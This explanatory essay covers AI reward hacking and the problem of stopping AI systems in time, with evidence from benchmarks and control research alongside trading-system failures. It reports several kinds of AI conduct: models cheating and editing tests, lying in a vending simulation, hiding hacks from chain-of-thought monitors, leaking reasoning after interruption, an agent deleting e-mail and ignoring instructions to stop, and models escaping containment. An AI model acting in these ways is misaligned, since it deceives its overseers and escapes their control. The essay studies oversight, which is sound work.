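Models seem much more likely to cheat when they find a problem difficult. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a November study of programming agents, found that models usually began with an honest attempt and searched the project's stored history for an answer only when they got stuck. They rarely did this on easy problems. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues had found that average cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent when models could resubmit after failing. A developer who tests a model only on easy work may therefore underestimate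 how often it cheats.

Two recent benchmarks try to compare models directly. The non-profit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench, which hides a file containing the answer in each task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for xAI's Grok. Slightly earlier figures in 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* put the lowest rate at 48.2 per cent, for OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of game tasks but in every task that involved writing complex reports or answering knowledge questions.

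In December, the security company Gray Swan published lower rates for the leading models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8 per cent of trials, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates at the high end of the range, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

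Opus 5.5 scores 11 per cent on one benchmark and 4.1 per cent on the other, so these numbers don't measure a fixed trait. They do show that a model can be capable without cheating often. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two that generally found they do, though in each study one company's models were an exception. He also lists one that found the opposite.

Even a low rate adds up. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an agent meets 50 such opportunities in a day and takes each with a probability of 0.8 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it takes at least one is

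$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$$

or about one day in three. Evidence from ordinary use is thinner than evidence from tests, but Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce of real programming sessions. It looked for models that lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

### What reduced the behaviour

Some simple changes worked very well in one setting but hardly at all in another. The strict instructions in the table told models to stop and explain if a test was wrong, instead of writing code to pass it.

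| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | GPT-5, larger tasks | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to hand the task back to a person | GPT-5, larger tasks | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to hand the task back to a person | o3, larger tasks | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
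| "Please do not cheat" | o3, one research task | 80% | 80% | Rogero |

Letting a model hand a task back gives it an alternative when it cannot succeed honestly, which is when much of the cheating seems to begin. However, this option reduced cheating far less in Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried a similar option in three of their settings. It sharply reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but rates for the others stayed level or rose slightly. They also told models exactly which exploit to avoid, which brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but helped much less with programming. They expect such warnings to work less well in practice because developers won't know every exploit in advance.

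Taking away the opportunity to cheat is more reliable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests stopped them from editing the tests and preserved their performance, though other tricks still worked.

Developers can also intervene during training, most obviously by penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the monitor can't detect, and prefers to repair the flaw in the scoring. Anthropic had some success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. A model that then does so is following instructions, so training does not also reinforce disobedience. Rogero reports that this worked better against the wider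 misbehaviour than penalties or human feedback did, but that the reason it works is poorly understood and later research has found gaps in it.

### Are these only bugs in the tests?

The racing boat and the evolved sorting program can fairly be described as ordinary software faults. Somebody wrote a bad scoring rule, a program exploited it, and the remedy is to fix the rule. A programmer might say the same of all these cases. Some of the newer evidence is also open to dispute. CheatBench did not explicitly forbid models to use the planted files, and a person who found an answer in a shared folder might reasonably use it. METR counted attempts by o3 to read answers that did not exist, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was cheating.

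The objection is weaker against the controlled experiments. In *ImpossibleBench* the faulty test is deliberate, and the instructions explain what to do about it. Every model faces the same fault, so the fault can't explain why some models exploit it and others don't. The same is true of Gray Swan's scenarios, where rates run from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues argue that the instructions in most of their settings must have been clear enough to follow, because at least one model rarely exploited each of those settings.

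In other cases, the test works correctly but the goal is incomplete. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, an article on the safety reports that accompany new models, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business for a year with the goal of maximising profit. It earned much more than earlier models, partly by lying and fixing prices. In one exchange it promised a customer a refund, then considered whether to pay the $3.50, reasoning that "every dollar counts". The simulation measured profit correctly, but the stated goal left out honesty, much as the goal set by the owner of Wiener's bottle factory left out sales.

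### What this does to Wiener and Samuel

The evidence strongly supports the first half of Wiener's case, that a machine can reach its stated goal by a strategy that defeats what people intended. This happens in games, office work and programming, sometimes even after people have explicitly forbidden the strategy. How often it happens varies widely.

His explanation, literal-mindedness, needs revising. It fits the racing boat very well but not o3, which could state that its plan went against the user's intention. This weakens Pinker's argument that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. Some models evidently understand, at least well enough to answer the question correctly, and exploit the score anyway.

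In CoinRun, the researchers specified the correct purpose first, as Wiener advised, but the program still learned to run to the right. People therefore also have to check what a system has learned by testing it in conditions that differ from its training.

These experiments are consistent with Samuel's claim about origins. Their results can be explained without assuming that a machine has a will, and every learned behavior came from training procedures that people wrote, applied to data and tasks that people supplied.

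Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" is harder to apply to a model that edits a test after being told not to. He could answer that the developers gave the model two conflicting instructions, one in words and one through training rewards, and that the model followed the one they had enforced more strongly. This is probably close to the truth, and it puts the responsibility on the developers, where Samuel thought it belonged. But the developers found out which instruction was stronger only by watching what the model did.

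## Can people tell in time that a system should be stopped?

A machine that departs from people's intent does less damage if they stop it early. Wiener doubted that they would stop it in time. He wrote that criticism of a machine may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant", since people may not understand what it did until it has finished. How serious this problem is depends on how long people take to notice trouble and respond.

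### Where the time goes

Suppose a machine does harm at a steady rate $r$. The harm it does before it stops is then

$$H = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

These are the delays in Wiener's condition for a useful interruption, measured here from when the harm starts. Deciding includes working out what is wrong.

Wiener's bottle factory, with the invented figures used earlier, makes 3,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. Suppose the owner first checks his stock after 170 days, takes nine days to decide what to do and needs one day to shut the factory down. By then he has 540,000 unsold bottles. A switch that worked instantly would have spared him 3,000, about half of one per cent. If he had checked his stock every week, he would have noticed the surplus within seven days and ended up with at most 51,000 unsold bottles.

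A trading program can cause harm in minutes, but the same calculation applies. Suppose it loses $10,000 a second, and its owners take 20 minutes to notice, 5 minutes to decide and 10 seconds to switch it off. They lose $15.1 million. An instant switch would save them $100,000, while an alarm after one minute would save $11.4 million, so what they mainly lack is information, like Wiener's patient with ataxia.

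Harm often speeds up, so each minute of delay does more damage than the one before. If the rate of loss doubles every five minutes, slightly more than half of the total damage happens in the last five minutes before the stop, and stopping five minutes sooner would prevent that share.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

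Knight's router received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One old routine, Power Peg, used a counter to track when an order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without testing the routine again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

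When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and, without its counter, kept on trading. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. That is almost 1,500 trades a second, and a loss of about $10 million for each minute it ran. (The loss per minute is only an average, because Knight lost the money on positions it still held when the orders stopped.)

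Knight had plenty of warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts.

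People noticed something was wrong almost as soon as trading started, but they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it was. The account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The main monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display position limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

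Knight's staff needed to understand the fault to repair it, but they could have stopped the losses knowing only that the router was sending orders nobody wanted. The SEC found that the staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would also have held up genuine orders, so people without guidance might understandably look for a repair first.

Power Peg was not a learning machine, so the case is relevant only to Wiener's argument about time. It was easier in one respect than the cases he feared, because people had written every line of the code and could read it, while a learned strategy has no such text. But Knight was badly prepared. The SEC thought a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode, so Knight's 45 minutes are a poor guide to how long a well-run firm would need.

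### A stop that needed no human judgement

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. An automatic limit could have stopped the router without anyone understanding the fault. By the end, the firm had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and an automatic cut-off would have acted within the first second.

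In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had an automatic stop in place for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), a program that was to sell 75,000 of these contracts sold about 35,000, worth some $1.9 billion, in the minutes before 2:45 p.m., when there were already too few buyers. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, said that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, and the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

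No person could have noticed a half-second fall and responded before it ended. The system that paused trading did not need to know who was selling or why. According to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which led to the recovery. The company had an interest in this explanation. Slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the two regulators involved, also date the rebound from the pause, though nobody can know what prices would have done without it.

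The pause had a narrow effect. The selling program carried on until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and a second shortage of buyers developed at about the time of the pause. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* recounts that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. The SEC and the exchanges also agreed to try a similar trigger on individual shares, which would halt trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10 per cent within five minutes.

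### What a preset trigger can replace

A preset trigger can work without anyone understanding the fault if it measures the harm itself, or something that reliably accompanies it. A working limit on Knight's account would have worked equally well whether the cause was forgotten code, a bad formula or a typing error. Engineers can therefore guard against a fault they have never imagined, provided that it does a kind of damage they have thought to measure. This qualifies Wiener's view that failsafe devices are worth very little against a danger nobody has recognised.

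The harm from false alarms must also be small enough to accept. Suppose a needless pause costs traders $50,000 and happens 20 times a year. That comes to $10 million over ten years, so the trigger is worth having if it prevents one larger loss in that time. The exchange could use a sensitive trigger because most traders lose little by waiting five seconds. A machine that loses a month's work whenever it stops would need a much less sensitive one.

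Preset triggers can't respond to damage that nobody measures. In Wiener's war game, designers who forgot to include the cities in the score would probably forget to include them in the alarm. Knight had a control that capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but its orders on 1 August were dangerous because of their number. The control also didn't apply to the 212 orders that started the trouble, because they had arrived before the market opened.

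Firms tend to add triggers after accidents, and these may be too specific to prevent the next one. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It didn't ask whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons. The exchange's pause has a similar weakness. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the American regulators thought the pause had worked well in May 2010 but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

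### Reading a model's reasoning while it works

Where no trigger fits, people have to see what a system is doing and judge it. Samuel could print his program's sixteen weights, but a modern language model has far too many for anyone to read. But many models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they act, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to cheat on a task often write out the plan plainly, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model can read this text and raise an alarm. A person might need days to find the same trick in 10,000 lines of finished code.

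Google monitors the reasoning and actions of its Gemini 4 Argon model during a task and can stop the task if the model goes beyond what the user intended, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques.

The method works only if models keep writing down what they are doing, and training can change that. If a model loses some reward when it mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the loss by taking fewer shortcuts or just by mentioning them less.

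Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning some of its hacks.

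If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, these percentages imply the following changes for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacks that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. The model evidently used far fewer of the telltale words even when it mentioned a hack. Anyone judging the run by counting those words would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Google says it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

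Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this measure is too harsh, because a hint can shape the written reasoning without the model naming it.

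Giving a monitor more text does not always help it. Exame reports a simulated security exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor, and the institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. In other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

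Missed violations matter a great deal for the delay. Let $m$ be the share of violations that a monitor misses, and suppose that people eventually find those by other means. The average time to notice is then

$$(1 - m)\,t_{\text{monitor}} + m\,t_{\text{people}}$$

Suppose the monitor detects a violation in 10 seconds and people take three hours to find one it misses. The average detection time is about 34 minutes if the monitor misses 19 per cent of violations, and about 92 minutes if it misses 51 per cent. An instant monitor would shorten either average by only a few seconds, so speed matters little unless the monitor misses very few violations.

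### Reading what a model does not write

Some researchers try to directly read a model's internal activity, which is represented as long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another to reconstruct the list from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have contained.

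Anthropic's researchers used this technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed them with other methods. They needed that confirmation because the technique's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

Interpretability research has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety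 work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use, based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also describes investigations into why models misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such an investigation may prevent the next incident, but it begins after the harm, which is when Wiener expected people to understand the problem.

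### An agent that carried on

Sometimes a person sees the problem immediately but can't stop the system in time. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had begun deleting her e-mail without her approval. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of e-mails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces her posts.

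In terms of the delay model, Yue lost her time on acting. She knew what was wrong and what she wanted, so a better switch would have helped her far more than it would have helped the factory owner. She may already have had one. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* says the single word "stop" reportedly makes OpenClaw abort its work. Yue's messages included "do not do that" and longer variations, but never "stop" alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says the command is built into OpenClaw's software, so it presumably doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

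Yue said her inbox was too big for the agent's working memory, so OpenClaw compressed its record of the session and lost her original instruction. This explains why the deletions started but not why the agent did not obey her later messages. The deletions may already have been queued, since the user who told her about the stop command advised repeating it if several tasks were waiting. The story is based on Yue's own account and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledged that it might not be real. If it is accurate, testing gave her false confidence, because the agent had worked well for weeks on a practice inbox too small to trigger the compression.

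## Why stopping a system partway can destroy its usefulness

Yue lost nothing by stopping OpenClaw, because she had not wanted it to delete anything yet. The choice is harder when a system is, or may be, doing useful work. Whoever interrupts it gets a half-finished result instead of a finished one, and this loss makes an off switch even less of a safeguard than Wiener thought.

### What a half-finished run is worth

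Some work is worth almost nothing until it is complete. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) mentions that OpenAI assembled 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If someone switches off such a group an hour before it finds a proof, the company has paid for nearly all the work and has no proof, though some intermediate results may help the next attempt.

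In other work, the results get worse before they get better. In checkers, a player may give up one piece to capture two on the next turn, and anyone who counts the pieces in between will conclude that the player is losing. Samuel's program looked further ahead when captures were pending, so it did not score a board in the middle of an exchange.

People who supervise a machine may have no rule for when to wait out a loss. Suppose a sound trading strategy usually falls $40,000 behind before it earns $100,000. An automatic limit of $30,000 will stop most of the good runs near their worst point and make a temporary loss permanent. Samuel could wait for an exchange in checkers to finish because it lasts only a few moves and his program could work out the result. In most work nobody can work out the result in advance, and a failing strategy also looks bad partway through. It helps to decide beforehand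 how large the early losses should get and when they should end.

A half-finished state can also do harm. A phone that loses power while replacing its own software may never start again, even though it worked before the update and would have worked after it. Stopping Knight Capital's orders was clearly right, but when they finally stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of positions it did not want, and it lost money getting rid of them.

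The person who has to take over from a stopped system may also be unprepared. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controls do the routine work and a human operator steps in when they fail. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such time and must act on very little information. His skills may have faded from lack of use. The controls may also have hidden the trouble by compensating for it until they no longer could, so it is likely to be serious by the time he takes over.

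John Glenn could fly his spacecraft by hand when its automatic control malfunctioned. But an engineer who stops a programming agent after several thousand changes may find it quicker to throw the work away than to understand it, even if most of it is good.

### When to stop

These costs fit into a simple rule. Let $V$ be the value of the finished work if the system's strategy is sound, $H$ the harm if it is not, and $p$ the probability that it is not. Let $S$ be the value of the half-finished state that a stop would leave, which is negative if that state is worse than never having started. Carrying on is worth $(1-p)V - pH$ on average, so people should stop when

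$$S > (1-p)V - pH \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{V - S}{V + H}$$

Suppose the finished work is worth 100 and an unsound strategy would do 1,000 of harm. The probability at which people should stop then depends a great deal on what the stop leaves behind:

| Value of the half-finished state | Stop if the chance of an unsound strategy is above |
|---|---|
| 60 (most of the work is usable) | 3.6% |
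| 0 (nothing gained or lost) | 9% |
| −20 (some clearing up) | 11% |
| −300 (serious damage) | 36% |

In the last case, people should let the system carry on even if they think there is one chance in three that it will do great harm. But on these figures it was worth starting only if $p$ was below 9 per cent, because they could have avoided any loss by not starting it. If they discover partway through that $p$ is 20 per cent, they lose 120 on average by carrying on and 300 by stopping, so they should let it run even though they should never have started it. Wiener wanted people to get the purpose right beforehand because they might be too slow to interfere. The loss from stopping partway is a further reason, and it applies even to people who are fast enough.

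Unlike the other harms, early losses can mislead people about $p$ as well as lower $S$. A supervisor who sees that the player has lost a piece may put the chance of a bad strategy at 50 per cent when it is really 5 per cent.

The rule also assumes that a stop leaves the same value behind whether the strategy was sound or not. Suppose instead that stopping a sound strategy leaves 0, but that an unsound one has already done half its harm by then. Stopping then prevents only the other 500, and the threshold rises from 9 to about 17 per cent, so late stops are harder to justify. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which people often have. Waiting makes sense if what they expect to learn is worth more than the harm they risk in the meantime.

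### Needless stops and longer tasks

A supervisor who follows the rule will sometimes stop a sound run, and so will any automatic monitor. For a short task this is a nuisance. For a long one that is worth nothing until it is complete, it can be ruinous. If $q$ is the chance of a needless stop in any hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that a run of $n$ hours finishes is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With a 5 per cent chance of a needless stop each hour, 95 per cent of one-hour runs finish, but only 25 per cent of 27-hour runs do. Cutting the chance to 1 per cent an hour raises the share of 27-hour runs that finish to 76 per cent.

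The 27-hour figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for METR that measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The best public models now complete half of the tasks that would take such a person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. One more doubling would bring it to 54 hours. At a 5 per cent risk per hour, only 6 per cent of runs that long would finish.

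These are hours of human work, and a model may finish the same task much faster. If it needed only three hours, 86 per cent of runs would avoid a needless stop at the same hourly rate. But a monitor responds to a system's actions, and a system that works nine times as fast takes nine times as many actions in an hour. Suppose a task takes 2,000 actions. If the monitor wrongly stops the run at one action in 10,000, 82 per cent of runs finish. At one in 1,000, only 14 per cent do. So a monitor that was good enough for the one-hour tasks of early 2025 may stop far too many runs of the longer tasks models can do now, even if its error rate has not risen.

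### What happens when researchers interrupt a model

Language models that reason at length before answering are convenient for experiments because researchers can cut the reasoning off at any point and see what is left. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics and programming problems. They let a model finish its reasoning once, then repeated the run and interrupted it at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through. They used models whose weights are public because the companies that sell access to other models don't let users interrupt the reasoning.

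In the simplest test, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning and made it answer at once. Its answers were generally more accurate when they let it reason for longer. Computer scientists call a procedure *anytime* if it can give a usable answer whenever someone stops it and a better one if they wait. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models behave almost like this.

That is good news for anyone who wants to stop a model early, but it describes averages over many problems. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems suddenly, at a different moment for each. Its average accuracy will climb smoothly, even though each run goes from worthless to fully useful in a single moment. A person who stops one run doesn't know whether that moment has passed.

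The models also didn't always stop reasoning when told to. When the researchers interrupted them early on hard problems, some wrote answers up to ten times as long as usual and continued their reasoning there. In programming tasks they often continued it in the code comments, even when the researchers had demanded code immediately. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". Besides using extra computation, it can lead a supervisor who has closed one channel to believe that the work has ended when it has moved to another.

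A gentler interruption, such as only asking the models for a faster answer, could do more damage. They coped well with easy problems, but on harder ones some abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. This "panic" accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, which was up to 30 per cent.

The largest losses came from corrections. Here the researchers changed a problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then told it the right conditions partway through. In one programming task, for example, a jury's scores ran from 1 upwards, and the model had first read that they started at 0. Performance fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. In roughly 80 per cent of the errors the model doubted the correction and did not properly take it in, although its instructions had told it that corrections might come. (The researchers checked that the models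 were not just remembering the published answers. Without the correction, they almost never gave the answer to the original problem.)

Wu and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. After the correction, they added a short passage, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the correction came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on competition mathematics, but some models still did badly on programming. Where the remedy worked, correcting a model usually took less reasoning than starting again. One model's total reasoning on programming tasks never exceeded 110 per cent of the normal amount, even after a late correction, whereas abandoning a run at the 90 per cent mark and restarting takes 190 per cent. The obvious danger is that a model that accepts any correction marked as verified will also accept a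 forged one.

Making the reasoning more compact did not help. When a model used a method that has it think in brief notes, its panic rate on competition mathematics was 13.1 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent without the notes. Larger models were not much better at handling a sudden stop, except on the hardest mathematics, though the smallest model tested was clearly worse at using corrections.

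In all these experiments the model only thinks and takes no actions, so the worst that stopping it can cause is a wrong answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies interruptions on websites, where an agent acts as it goes. Its benchmark has 165 tasks in settings such as an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. Partway through each task, a simulated user interrupts the agent to add, revise or withdraw a requirement. Withdrawals test something the mathematics problems don't, because the agent may already have acted on the requirement. For example, if a shopper no longer wants a lamp that the agent has put in the basket, the agent has to remove it as well as stop looking for lamps.

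Voice assistants have trouble resuming after an interruption. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five of them by interrupting while they were reporting the results of a task. They had been instructed to resume. On average, they returned to the unfinished report 74 per cent of the time after a simple request to pause, but only 49 per cent of the time after a question from the user. They also lost track of how much the user had heard. One cause is that an assistant sends out speech faster than the user's device plays it, so if it counts everything it has sent as delivered, it skips the part the user never heard. Bainbridge's operator does not know what the machine was doing when it stopped, whereas here the machine itself has lost its place, and the user misses some of the result after an interruption that was meant to be harmless.

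### Building systems that stop well

An engineer might reply that this describes badly built systems. Databases, banks and factories have had to survive power cuts for decades, and their designers have developed good ways to handle them.

The most familiar remedy is the *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the work from which a system can resume. The 27-hour run, with a 5 per cent chance of a needless stop each hour, takes about 60 hours on average to finish if every stop sends it back to the beginning. If it saves its work every three hours, and resuming takes no time, the average falls to about 30. Turing's mechanic, who could return a learning machine to an earlier state, was using a checkpoint.

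A checkpoint also changes the decision about stopping, because people can pause a run, check whether anything is wrong and then resume. Suppose a pause loses 2, in the units used above, and always reveals whether the strategy is sound. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 0.2 per cent, because the expected loss it avoids, $1{,}000p$, is greater than 2. Without the checkpoint, and with nothing to show for an abandoned run, the threshold for stopping was 9 per cent. People who can pause with little loss can therefore act on suspicions that they would otherwise have to ignore.

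An all-or-nothing *transaction* prevents harmful half-finished states. When a bank moves £500 between two accounts, it must never take the money from one without adding it to the other. The database therefore prepares both changes and makes them take effect together. If anything interrupts the transaction before then, neither change happens. In the earlier example, a transaction would raise the value of a half-finished run from −300 to 0 and lower the threshold for stopping from 36 to 9 per cent. But an interrupted transaction achieves nothing, so using one for a long task brings back the problem of needless stops. This is one reason designers usually keep transactions short.

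If a task is too long for one transaction, a designer can divide it into steps and give each step a *compensating action* that makes up for it. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel can cancel the flight if someone stops it before it finds a room. Compensation seldom restores the original state exactly; the traveller, for example, may still pay a cancellation fee. Someone also has to carry out the compensating action, and the agent can't cancel the flight if the person who stops it also cuts off its access to the airline's website.

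The remaining method is to let a system stop only at *safe stopping points*, as a lift stops at floors and not between them, though this takes longer. If stopping now would leave damage of 300, and stopping at the next safe point in five minutes would leave damage of 20, waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm during those five minutes is below 280. With a slow machine, it usually is. Knight's orders were costing it about $10 million a minute, so a safe stopping point five minutes away would have been no use.

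### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models twice in the late summer of 2026, which gives some idea of how well the reply holds up. Training is a favourable case because engineers routinely save copies of a model as it learns, and stopping a model that stays inside its test environment leaves no outside work half done.

In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, which is the least harmful kind of stop because no half-finished work can be damaged. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays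 to research, with a significant number of jobs still waiting for safer environments when the company announced the measures.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for future pauses, under which its monitors aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The teams must therefore stop a run even when they are unsure there is a problem, which is sensible if pausing does little harm and people can resume the run, but would be a bad policy if every pause destroyed the work.

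The next incident began on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

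The two pauses support the engineers' reply fairly well. OpenAI halted its main research for days or weeks, was able to start again, and mostly lost time. But TechSpot reported a detail that counts against the reply: the model that had reached the chatbot would not resume training, and OpenAI planned a fresh run with better alignment. The stop had not damaged that model, but the company evidently no longer wanted to build on what the model had learned. A checkpoint preserves bad habits along with good ones, so work can survive an interruption intact and still be worth little to its owners.

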